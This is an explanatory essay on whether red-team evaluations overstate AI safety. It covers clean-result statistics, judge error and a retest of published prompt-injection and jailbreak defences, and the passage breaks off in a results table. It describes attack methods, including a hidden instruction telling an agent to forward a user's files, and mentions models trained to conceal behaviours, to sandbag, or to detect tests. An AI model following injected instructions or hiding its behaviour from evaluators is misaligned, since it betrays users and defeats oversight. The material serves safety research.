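# Do Red-Team Evaluations Give False Confidence About AI Safety Measures?

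## What red-team evaluations do and what their results are taken to show

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, plan or organisation on behalf of its owners, so that they learn its weaknesses before an enemy does. Armies developed it, computer-security specialists adopted it, and AI developers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A *red-team evaluation* of an AI system is a structured attempt to make the system fail, run by people or programs acting as adversaries. Testers usually target the system's *safeguards*, which are measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help or taking harmful actions. One safeguard is refusal training, in which the developer trains the model to turn down dangerous requests. Another is a *classifier*, a smaller automated system that reads requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies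 as harmful. Developers also monitor accounts for signs of misuse.

Developers commonly publish summaries of these evaluations when they release a model, and governments, customers and journalists read them as evidence about safety. A *clean result*, an evaluation in which the testers found no failure of the kind they looked for, is harder to interpret than one in which they broke the system, because either strong safeguards or a weak search can produce it. A reader who cannot tell which one did risks *false confidence*, a belief in the system's safety that is stronger than the result supports.

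### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red-teaming to Kriegsspiel, a table-top game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy. In the Cold War exercises that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran for the US government, red stood for the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency, the American signals-intelligence service, brought the idea to computing in the 1980s, when it had independent evaluators attack classified systems as an intruder would. Sandia, a national security laboratory of the US Department of Energy, started a red team for networked computers in 1996. The team's clients included two very large corporations and several government agencies, and its leader, Ruth Duggan, reported in Sandia's *Keep telling yourself* that it had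 found specific weaknesses in every system it examined.

Security red teams break into buildings and networks, but the attackers' work changed when the target became a language model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described the change after the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference, where the White House co-hosted a contest and thousands of people signed up to attack eight language models. The contestants mostly typed, trying, for example, to coax a model into stating a wrong answer to a maths problem or revealing a fake credit card number. A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A *narrow jailbreak* unlocks only one behaviour or a few, while a *universal jailbreak* is one technique that unlocks most harmful requests in a whole domain, such as biological weapons. Testers set the threshold for "universal" differently, so two reports that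 use the word may not mean the same thing.

AI red teaming has dropped some of the older practice. CSET pointed out that a prompting contest doesn't cover model theft or the poisoning of training data. Majumdar and colleagues complain more broadly that military red teams questioned the plan itself and its assumptions, whereas AI red teams mostly attack a finished model. They want AI red teams to start at the beginning of a project by asking whether the problem calls for AI at all.

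Findings also became harder to interpret. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) compares findings about generative AI with ordinary software vulnerabilities, drawing on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, which had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. A software vulnerability can usually be reproduced and explained, and its severity is straightforward to assess. When a prompt draws a harmful answer from a language model, the tester may not know why it worked, which other prompts would work, or how often it would work again, since the model's output varies from one run to the next. Whether the answer counts as harmful may also be a matter of judgement.

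### Experts, crowds and attack programs

Red-team evaluations of AI systems take several forms, with very different resources. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six publicly reported exercises. Subject experts handpicked by developers did open-ended work, which in two of the six cases ran for six or seven months before the model's release. Such experts sometimes receive a version of the model without its safeguards. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, and people recruited at live events had time for only one task. Public events widen the range of testers, and *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI's real-world effects, treats them as a complement to expert testing. Bounty programmes, which developers borrowed from software security, pay outsiders for finding failures that meet stated conditions. They can attract skilled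 people the developer would not have thought to hire, but those people will look for the failures that earn a reward.

Attack programs do the same work at a scale people cannot match. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT, for instance, generates variations of a prompt, runs known attack strategies and scores the answers. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 20 relied on manual attempts, 42 combined manual attempts with AI, 14 used search algorithms that keep altering a prompt until an attack succeeds, and 28 attacked a chosen part of a system, such as its handling of less common languages. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes the state of the art as a mix of automated and manual attacks.

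Automated testing commonly produces an *attack success rate*, the share of attack attempts that a human or machine judge counts as successful. Its meaning depends on the attacks used. A *static test* uses a fixed set of attacks prepared without regard to the safeguard being tested. In an *adaptive attack*, the attacker changes the attack in response to the safeguard. A low rate on a static test shows that the safeguard stops most of those attacks, but not whether it would stop an attacker who has studied it.

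Each of these forms should be based on a *threat model*, a statement of who is assumed to attack, with what access and resources, and for what purpose. The threat models in the six exercises were more often broad ("harmful" behaviour of any kind) than specific, in the hope that testers would explore many risks. Some testers under time pressure instead kept returning to one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to get there.

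### Finding flaws and certifying safety

A developer can use a red team to find and fix flaws, or to support a claim that a system is safe enough to release. Security specialists distinguished between these purposes long before chatbots were tested this way. In a fact sheet, Sandia National Laboratories advised customers to order a security audit if they wanted to know whether their systems met a standard, and a red-team assessment if they faced capable or adaptive adversaries and needed to understand and mitigate vulnerabilities. Feffer and colleagues cite Wood and Duggan's 2000 warning that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one risks reducing the information people share about possible vulnerabilities.

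Red-team evaluations have a good record of finding flaws. In one Microsoft operation, testers found that a model that accepts both text and images usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the same kind of request was in the image. Such a finding gives engineers something to fix, even if the testers missed other flaws. *Red Teaming and Network Security*, the abstract of a panel at the NDSS Symposium, a security conference, describes the feedback as especially beneficial during development, when designers can still make changes easily.

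Certification requires a conclusion about attacks that nobody tried. *Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) explains the difficulty through an analogy with ordinary software, taken from Symons and Horner. The number of possible paths through even a simple program can grow exponentially with its branching points, so no one can test them all. Testers run a sample and infer the reliability of the whole program. To do this, they must assume how errors are distributed over the untested paths, which they do not know. The same problem applies to a language model and the prompts it may receive.

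Red teaming makes the sampling problem worse in one respect, because a red team's job is to look where it expects weaknesses and its attempts are therefore not a random sample. The attack success rate does not measure how often the system fails in ordinary use or how likely a determined attacker is to eventually get through. Even with random sampling, a run without failures would only set an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit would depend on the number of attempts.

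Fixing the flaws a red team finds does not show that a system is safe, either. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws*, a survey from the 1990s, describes how early computer security analysts used "penetrate and patch," looking for flaws and trying to remove them. In most cases the work never ended, because more flaws kept appearing and some fixes introduced new ones.

Even so, the second use has a practical reason. Somebody has to decide whether to release a model, and red-team results are among the better evidence available. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, defined red teaming as an effort "to find flaws and vulnerabilities", then called for guidelines on using it to assess safety and trustworthiness. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with input from over 100 experts,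 developers' own policies commonly require an analysis of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, or a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a particular context. Red teaming often informs both.

### The premises behind "nobody broke it"

A clean red-team result means that the testers did not break the system. Concluding from this that the system is safe enough requires at least five more premises.

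1. *The testers were as able and as persistent as real attackers.* A crowdworker with 50 minutes is a poor stand-in for someone with a month to spare. Real attackers also pool their work: as Bullwinkel and colleagues note, handmade jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums.

2. *The testers looked for the failures that matter.* In the papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 69 of 104 dealt only with harms whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that the survey's authors consider unacceptable in any context, such as leaks of private data. Risks that take longer to probe may go untested altogether when time is short.

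3. *The testers resembled the people who will use or attack the system.* Skill is not the whole of resemblance. Many researchers develop mathematically sophisticated attacks, while real attackers tend to use simple ones. Some users have no hostile intent at all, and Microsoft's team has therefore also played people in distress who turn to a chatbot for advice. Language and culture matter too, since a team working in English learns little about harms that depend on another country's politics.

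4. *The judge counted successes correctly.* Language models now do much of the judging. In Microsoft's experience they work well for simple tasks, such as recognising hate speech, and less reliably in medicine, cybersecurity or weapons of mass destruction, where only subject experts can assess an answer accurately. A judge's errors go straight into the attack success rate.

5. *The system tested is the system deployed.* Products wrap a model in filters, databases and other software, so an attack on the bare model may fail against the product, and a flaw in the product may be invisible in the model. Later training can undo safeguards: Spelda and Stritecky cite an experiment in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to break a model's alignment, its trained tendency to respond as its developer intended. Even an unchanged model may act differently after release, since models have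 become better at telling a test from real use.

Showing that a system has a flaw requires far fewer assumptions than showing that it has none. When testers find a flaw, the result holds if someone judged the harmful answer correctly and the flaw exists in the version that people use. The testers' skill and the breadth of their search affect only what else they might have found. A red-team exercise can therefore provide strong evidence that a weakness exists but only weak evidence that one doesn't.

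If one of the premises fails, a clean result covers less than it seemed to, but it is still useful. Experts who spend months testing for risks from one kind of weapon and find nothing have learned something about those risks, and a static test can show that known attacks no longer work. No amount of testing, however, can define what is safe "enough". Bengio and colleagues note in the International AI Safety Report that there is no established way to validate, before release, a developer's decision about how much risk to accept. The following cases, from 2023 to 2026, test the five premises against later or independent results and against what happened in use.

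### Two sources of false confidence

False confidence can come from the test itself or from how people interpret its result. A flawed test can produce a result that overstates safety. For example, if a model acting as judge recognises only half of the harmful answers, a true attack success rate of 10 percent will appear as 5 percent, and even a careful reader of the published figure will be misled. Weak testers who fail to break the model have a similar effect if the developer presents them as capable adversaries.

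In the second case, the result is accurate but readers infer too much from it. Suppose ten biologists spend two weeks trying, in English, to get a chatbot to help with a pathogen, and correctly report that they failed. Their result does not show that the chatbot handles suicidal users well or that it would withstand a year of attacks. Better attacks and better judges would do little to prevent this error, but it helps if testers report what they did and did not test.

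Spelda and Stritecky argue that the second kind is built into the way companies present their work. They say that alignment methods and red teaming cannot support the safety guarantees policymakers want, and that the visible routine of testing, together with announcements of further research, has made safety claims acceptable to the public and regulators. Their argument about companies' practices and public statements is conceptual. It gives a reason to expect over-reading but does not measure how much readers believe.

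### Is it "security theater"?

The best-known criticism comes from Feffer and colleagues, who ask in their subtitle whether red teaming is a "silver bullet or security theater". Security theater means measures that reassure people without making them much safer. Besides the 104 papers, Feffer and colleagues studied the DEF CON contest and exercises on Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher and two generations of Anthropic's Claude. They also analysed public comments to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in which even firms with experience of red teaming asked for concrete guidance.

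All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Only three resulted in public examples of the harmful behaviour; one team published all 38,961 of its attacks. None disclosed its full monetary cost. Developers often did not specify their fixes, so outsiders could not tell whether a problem had gone away. Feffer and colleagues warned that red teaming could become "approval-stamping", in which a company cites the fact that it ran a test as its assurance of safety. Yet they also found that in every case red teaming had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They call red teaming theatre when it is used to answer every safety concern, and recommend it as one kind of evaluation among several.

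Six cases drawn from public reports and news stories cannot show how common any of this was, and the survey acknowledges that companies may do more in private. None of the exercises stopped a release, but this is also ambiguous, since a developer who fixes the problems testers found may have good reason to go ahead. The survey is best read as a description of practice up to early 2024. By 2025, tests had changed how some models were released. The International AI Safety Report records that several companies added safeguards to new models because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons.

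Bengio and colleagues are blunter in that report than Feffer's group about evaluations that find no risks. They write that the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low, because flaws often evade detection, particularly when red teams have limited access or resources. They say the outcome can depend on who is on the team, what instructions it receives, how many rounds of attack it makes and which tools the model can use. They also cite researchers who question whether red teaming gives reliable and reproducible results at all. They value its flexibility, because a red team can design inputs for a particular system and search for the worst case, while a benchmark gives every model the same standard tasks.

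Practitioners who defend red teaming tend to do so on the ground that it can find new harms. Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish it in this way from safety benchmarking, which measures harms that people have already defined. They do not promise that it will make a system secure, and one of their eight lessons is that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". They aim to raise the cost of a successful attack well above what the attacker would gain, through repeated rounds of attack and repair such as Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. By their own account, the cost of jailbreaking most models was still low in early 2025.

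Critics and practitioners agree more than the phrase "security theater" suggests. Neither group treats a clean red-team result as a guarantee of safety, but how much it should count in a release decision is still an open question. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues list red teaming among the methods that can play a central part in safety cases, but they caution in the same chapter that red teams sometimes miss vulnerabilities.

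## A test with no failures: how much it can prove

Suppose a red team sends 520 harmful requests to a chatbot, gets one answer to each, and finds no harmful answers. That is a realistic number of requests, since AdvBench, one of the most widely cited public sets of harmful prompts, contains 520. Assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes, that the prompts are a random sample of the requests that matter, and that each answer is independent of the others. Even under these generous assumptions, the chatbot could still fail on a good many other requests.

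### The rule of three

If the model gives harmful answers at a true rate p, each request has a 1 − p chance of getting a harmless answer, and the chance that all 520 do is (1 − p)^520. At a true rate of 1 percent, that chance is about 0.5 percent. At 0.1 percent, it is 59 percent, so a model that answers harmfully once in a thousand requests will pass this test more often than it fails.

To get an upper limit, statisticians conventionally find the rate p at which n prompts would have only a 5 percent chance of producing no harmful answers. They set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, or about −3. For small rates, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p is about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the medical journal JAMA. For 520 prompts,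 the rule gives 0.58 percent, and the exact calculation gives 0.57 percent, or one harmful answer in 174.

The limit of 0.57 percent means that if the true rate were any higher, a test like this would come out clean less than one time in 20. It does not mean that the rate is below 0.57 percent with a probability of 95 percent, and it is not an estimate of the rate, which may be zero. Over a million comparable requests, a rate at the limit would produce about 5,700 harmful answers. To lower the limit to one harmful answer per million, the testers would need about three million clean answers.

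### What a clean result does to the odds

An upper limit doesn't tell a decision-maker how far to change their mind. Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, approaches this by comparing two hypotheses about the same model. Under the first its risk is elevated, with a harm rate of 0.1 percent. Under the second the risk is acceptable and the rate is half that, 0.05 percent. (Kaur chose a halving because it is the improvement that safety reports most commonly claim.)

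The chance of 520 harmless answers is 59.4 percent at the higher rate and 77.1 percent at the lower one. Dividing the first by the second gives a *likelihood ratio* of 0.77. A ratio of 1 would mean that the result fits both hypotheses equally well and is no evidence for either, and 0.77 is close to 1. Multiplying the odds held before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. Someone who thought the hypotheses equally likely, with odds of 1 to 1, ends with odds of 0.77 to 1. Their probability that the model has the higher rate falls from 50 percent to 43.5 percent.

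The same test is far more informative about common failures. In every case in the table below, the acceptable rate is half the elevated one, and the reader initially considers the two rates equally likely.

| Elevated rate | Likelihood ratio of a clean result on 520 prompts | Probability of the elevated rate afterwards | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 6.8% | 458 |
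| 0.1% | 0.77 | 43.5% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 49.3% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 0.997 | 49.9% | 460,514 |

The last column uses a formula in which the number of clean prompts needed is about −ln τ / (p(1 − r)). Here p is the elevated rate, r is the acceptable rate divided by p, and τ is the likelihood ratio the decision-maker requires (0.1 for a tenfold change). Each tenfold drop in the harm rate requires about ten times as many prompts.

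How small τ should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay. Starting from even odds, the regulator needs the odds to change a hundredfold, which takes 915 clean prompts at a rate of 1 percent, 9,204 at 0.1 percent and 92,097 at 0.01 percent. The first number is within reach of ordinary practice, but the other two exceed the largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed, which has 2,100 items.

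Rearranged, the formula gives the lowest harm rate for which a test of a given size can provide useful evidence. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that anyone could feasibly run. That many trials can't change the odds even twofold for harm rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, or tenfold for rates below about 4.6 in 100,000. Under these assumptions, no feasible set of prompts can certify safety against rarer failures, however varied the prompts are. Kaur doesn't claim that help with biological or chemical weapons is this rare, because those rates are contested and mostly unmeasured. If it is, the evidence for safety will have to come from something other than a larger set of prompts.

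The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur says, and the harm rates are assumed, not measured. The contribution is to show that developers can work out before a test what they could justifiably claim if it found no failures.

Kaur concludes that, with 520 prompts, a clean result moves the odds further than a single harmful answer would whenever the elevated rate is above about 0.13 percent. This seems to contradict the usual view that a discovered flaw is stronger evidence than a clean result, but it is correct and less surprising than it sounds. If the elevated rate is 1 percent, we would expect about five harmful answers in 520 if the risk is elevated and two or three if it is acceptable. A single harmful answer is fewer than either, so it also favours safety. It cuts the odds of elevated risk about sevenfold, while a clean result cuts them about fourteenfold. The two results point in opposite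 directions only when the elevated rate is below about 0.27 percent. At 0.1 percent, a single harmful answer is the stronger evidence and raises the probability of elevated risk from 50 to about 61 percent.

All of this concerns how *often* a model fails. Whether it can give a particular harmful answer at all is a separate question, and one reproduced failure almost settles it. If the harm would be disastrous even once, whether the model can cause it usually matters more than how often.

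### When skilled attackers fail

To extend the analysis to expert red teams, which don't work from a fixed list of prompts, Kaur replaces the harm rate with two probabilities. The first, q1, is the chance that a team's campaign breaks an unsafe system, and the second, q0, is the chance that it breaks a system whose risk is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is (1 − q1) / (1 − q0).

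A team with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.1 fails against an unsafe system one time in ten and against a safe one nine times in ten, so the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. If the team fails, a reader who started at 50 percent should lower the probability that the system is unsafe to 10 percent. A fixed test would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence at a harm rate of 0.1 percent. Skilled red teaming can therefore avoid the limit that applies to prompt lists.

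A team with q1 = 0.9 and q0 = 0.9 has the same record against unsafe systems, but it also "breaks" nine safe systems out of ten, perhaps because it counts trivial lapses as successes. The ratio is 0.1/0.1, or 1. This team is equally likely to fail against either kind of system, so its failure should leave the reader at 50 percent. A weak team's failure is nearly as uninformative. With q1 = 0.1 and q0 = 0.05, the probability falls only to about 49 percent.

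The gap between q1 and q0 is therefore what counts. A high attack success rate is, at best, evidence about q1. Trials are also easy to overcount. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the result of the last, has run only one trial. A second trial requires someone else to start from scratch without the first person's notes.

Kaur's values for q1 and q0 are illustrations. The real values are rarely known, but a developer could estimate them by giving testers some systems with a planted flaw and some without, not telling them which is which, and counting how often they report one. Kaur calls a system with a known flaw a positive control and says that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how well their testers did on them.

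In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on hidden behaviours rather than jailbreaks. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained the models not to admit to it. The tester was a program built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right. It found the planted behaviour in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary conversation, and in 58.0 percent using its best tool, in which a second model generated many varied inputs.

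If we read these figures as q1 and generously set q0 at zero, a failed search would offer little reassurance. It would lower the probability of a hidden flaw from 50 to about 39 percent using conversation alone, or to about 30 percent using the best tool.

The success rate also depended heavily on the flaw. In ordinary conversation, the program found a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. With another tool, a collection of automatically generated test conversations, the counts were 37 and 41. The training method also mattered. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that learned their behaviour from written descriptions, but brought much smaller gains on models that learned it from examples. So q1 depends on both the tester and the flaw. A team that reliably finds planted flaws may still miss a real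 one that is better hidden, or one that the model conceals because it has detected the test.

AuditBench gives no value for q0, because every model had a planted behaviour and the program always had to name ten candidates. False alarms can be a serious problem. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers had to pick out models trained to hide their abilities. At first they classified only one of five models correctly and flagged all three harmless ones, though five models are too few to give reliable rates.

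### When 520 prompts are not 520 trials

The rule of three assumes that prompts are independent, but people who write test sets often paraphrase a limited number of templates. A model that refuses one prompt will probably refuse others based on the same template, so ten similar prompts provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. If the 520 prompts come in families of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1, they count as about 274 independent prompts, and the upper limit rises from 0.6 to about 1.1 percent. In families of 25 with the same correlation, they count as about 153, and the limit is about 2 percent. Kaur warns that the correction is approximate and recommends modelling the correlation directly, but either method raises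 the limit.

Repeated answers to the same prompt raise a similar difficulty. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that the model gave an answer judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 held-out prompts. But the testers had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in all. As Kaur points out, the published figures support a range of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of *prompts* with a harmful answer. The share of harmful *answers* matters too, because answers are what users receive, but nobody can calculate it from what Anthropic published.

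The word "comparable" in "a million comparable requests" also matters, because a clean result by itself limits the harm rate only for requests like those in the test. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and a second public set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. That is a reason not to apply the 0.57 percent to everyday traffic. It is weak evidence about whether the figure applies to attacks, because the real queries came from ordinary use and an attack set is supposed to look different.

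### Why attack success rates often cannot be compared

Many tests do produce failures, and testers then report an attack success rate. Readers use these rates to conclude that one model is safer than another, or that a new safeguard has helped. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Microsoft, argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that this conclusion often doesn't follow. Each rate estimates an underlying probability, and two rates are comparable only if those probabilities are comparable and both tests measure them accurately. Comparing two-year survival under a new medical treatment with three-year survival under an old one would be a similar mistake. The researchers found mismatches of this kind in well-known jailbreak research.

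#### Numbers of tries

Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89 percent for their own attack and 31 percent for a rival attack on the same model. Their attack drew 392 answers to each harmful request and counted as a success if the most promising one was harmful, while the rival attack drew only one answer per request.

A patient attacker whose account stays open can be almost certain to succeed eventually, even if each try rarely works. If one try succeeds with probability p, at least one of K independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. A request that works 1 percent of the time therefore has a 63 percent chance of working at least once in 100 tries, and a 98 percent chance in 392 tries.

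Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much of a jailbreak's reported success might come from retrying. They took 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks and put them, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that comparison. In the earlier study, the plain requests succeeded 31 percent of the time with one try each. With 50 tries, and the model set to vary its answers widely, 83 percent of the requests drew at least one answer that the judge counted as harmful. The best jailbreak in the earlier study had reached 88 percent with about 50 tries, and most of the others were below 60 percent. The two studies used different judges, so the figures can't be compared exactly, but if a sophisticated attack does only slightly better than repeating the plain request, its success rate is weak evidence that the sophistication helps.

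A second experiment, with 100 other requests, showed why the average success rate for a single try is a poor predictor of success over many tries. On a larger version of Llama 2, the single-try rate stayed near 20 percent across most settings, while success over 49 tries rose as the answers became more varied. At the more varied settings, fewer requests had almost no chance of working. The formula applies to each request separately. If one request in a hundred always works and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1 percent, and it is still 1 percent after a hundred tries at each.

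#### Goals

Success also depends on what the attacker was asking for. One of the 160 requests was for tips on using adult dating apps, which few people would call harmful. Ten others were meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activity, but Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules in one case, arguably in seven and not at all in two. A high success rate on such requests may show that the model is helpful. Comparisons between kinds of harm have a related weakness, since nothing ensures that the requests about crime are as difficult as those about hate speech.

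#### Judges

A judge's errors can make equally safe systems look different. The measured attack success rate is the true rate times the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, plus the rate of harmless answers times the share that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on two systems have a true success rate of 50 percent and the judge is right about 80 percent of the answers from each, yet the measured rates are 46 and 60 percent. This happens if the judge catches 76 percent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 16 percent of harmless ones from the first system, but catches 90 percent and wrongly flags 30 percent from the second.

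Real judges differ by more than this. In one study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge put an attack's success rate at 24 percent against Claude Haiku and 40 percent against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A language model judging the same attack put the rates at 64 and 36 percent, which reversed the order of the two models.

Judge error weakens the clean test too: a judge that misses half of all harmful answers doubles the upper limit, to about 1.1 percent.

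Chouldechova and colleagues don't extend their criticism to red teaming that simply looks for examples of failure.

### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

The clean test on 520 prompts also loses information, because it records each request as a pass whether the model would refuse it every time or comply once in 200 tries. Two groups of researchers have tried to recover that information and use it to predict failures that are unlikely to appear in a small test.

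In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, first estimate the probability that each request draws the harmful behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and the few largest pose the danger. The researchers plot the ten highest on a doubly logarithmic scale. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods, suggests that the highest values on this scale should rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests. The researchers extend that line to forecast how likely the worst request in a much larger set is to draw the behaviour.

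The group tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to predict the worst among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. In their tests of worst-request forecasts, the method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they give developers false confidence.

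A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a test with no failures gives no forecast of the worst request by itself. The evidence is also limited because, in most of their tests, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes much less computation than measuring the probability of any harmful answer. The forecasts depend on ten data points and can shift with the choice of test requests. They also covered sets of requests at most about a thousand times larger than the test set, while the services built on these models handle billions of requests a day.

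Estimating the small probabilities took the most computation, and newer methods need less. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how much harmful output a test misses when it samples only one answer per request. They gave five fairly small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. Llama 3.1 8B's single most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When the model answered each request 10,000 times, at least one answer was harmful for 74.0 percent of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

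These increases call for some caution because the judge was a language model. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, each request would have a 63 percent chance of at least one false alarm. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, so the 74 percent may overstate how many requests eventually get a harmful answer. The experiment also produced more than three million answers per model, far beyond Kaur's ceiling of 100,000 trials, but they came from only 313 requests and so amount to far fewer than three million independent trials.

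To avoid sampling on this scale, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal workings to make an unsafe version that often gives harmful answers, and collect answers from it. They score each harmful answer as the probability that the original model would have written it, divided by the probability that the unsafe version would, and each harmless answer as zero. The average score estimates the original model's harm rate for that request. These estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outside testers can't use it on a closed model without the developer's help.

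The group used this more efficient tool to check how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model rephrase 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to evade any safeguard. The probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, it went from less than one in a million to 19 percent on Phi-4. A clean result on one wording is therefore weak evidence that another wording is safe, even when the tester has sampled thousands of answers to the first.

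The spread of probabilities over many wordings was more useful. Angell and colleagues used 30 percent of the rephrased requests to predict, fairly accurately, how likely the remaining 70 percent were to include one above a given level of risk. Both sets came from the same pool, and Jones and colleagues likewise assumed that later requests would resemble the tested ones. Both methods can show what to expect from a much larger number of requests of the same kind, but they don't cover an attacker who studies the safeguard and devises a new kind.

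## Twelve published defences tested a second time

Many safeguards for language models, which researchers call *defences*, come from research papers in which the designers also report how well the safeguard resisted attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 of these defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but most of the rates in the second test were above 90 percent.

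The 14 authors came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and several other organisations. Their paper is an unusually direct test of the premise that testers are as able and persistent as real attackers, because they used stronger attacks against the same defences.

### Four kinds of defence

Two of the 12 defences were meant to stop jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues tested the other ten against *prompt injection*, in which a third party hides instructions in material that an AI system will read. The usual victim is the user of an AI *agent*, a program that carries out tasks with tools such as email or a calendar. An agent summarising a web page, for example, might read a hidden instruction to forward the user's private files.

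- Three defences change the prompt. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. RPO searches automatically for an extra instruction that blocks known attacks.
- Three change the model. The designers of Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign trained models on examples of attacks so that they would resist similar ones.
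- Four add a classifier that looks for attacks: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's proprietary Model Armor.
- Two rely on a secret. Data Sentinel asks a second model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and treats a failure as a sign that the text contains instructions. MELON runs the agent again but swaps the user's request for a dummy one. If the agent still takes the same actions, the instructions for them probably came from the untrusted text.

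The designers had mostly tested these defences either with fixed collections of attacks from earlier papers or with general-purpose attack programs that they had not adjusted to the defence. MetaSecAlign's reported attack success rate of 2 percent, for instance, came from the static attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated tasks for agents. Data Sentinel's designers did try some simple adaptive attacks, and they reported that their detector missed almost none.

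### How the second test worked

All the new attacks used the same loop of proposing candidate texts, scoring how close each came to success, and using the best to write the next batch. Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways.

The gradient attack uses the model's internal calculations to choose which words to swap, so it needs full access to the model. The group used it only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacking model makes five attempts at each target and receives the response and a score after each. Training then adjusts its weights to favour what worked. The search attack keeps a pool of attack texts and has Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite the promising ones. This attack could query the system up to 800 times per scenario.

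For the human attack, more than 500 people entered an online contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They watched the agent work and could revise their text after each attempt, but they didn't know which model they faced or whether it had a defence.

The group checked the successful attacks by hand, because attack programs often exploit weaknesses in the scoring. One program had raised its score by repeating the target phrase many times, which showed nothing about the defence.

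### From near zero to above 90 percent

The table covers seven of the defences, each combined with four models. Each cell gives two attack success rates in percent. The first is for a static attack, a single template that comes with AgentDojo, and the second is for the search attack. MetaSecAlign has its own column because it is a specially trained model.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B | GPT-5 Mini |
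|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 → 100 | 35 → 100 | 5 → 96 | 0 → 75 |
| Spotlighting | 28 → 99 | 28 → 99 | 1 → 99 | 0 → 47 |
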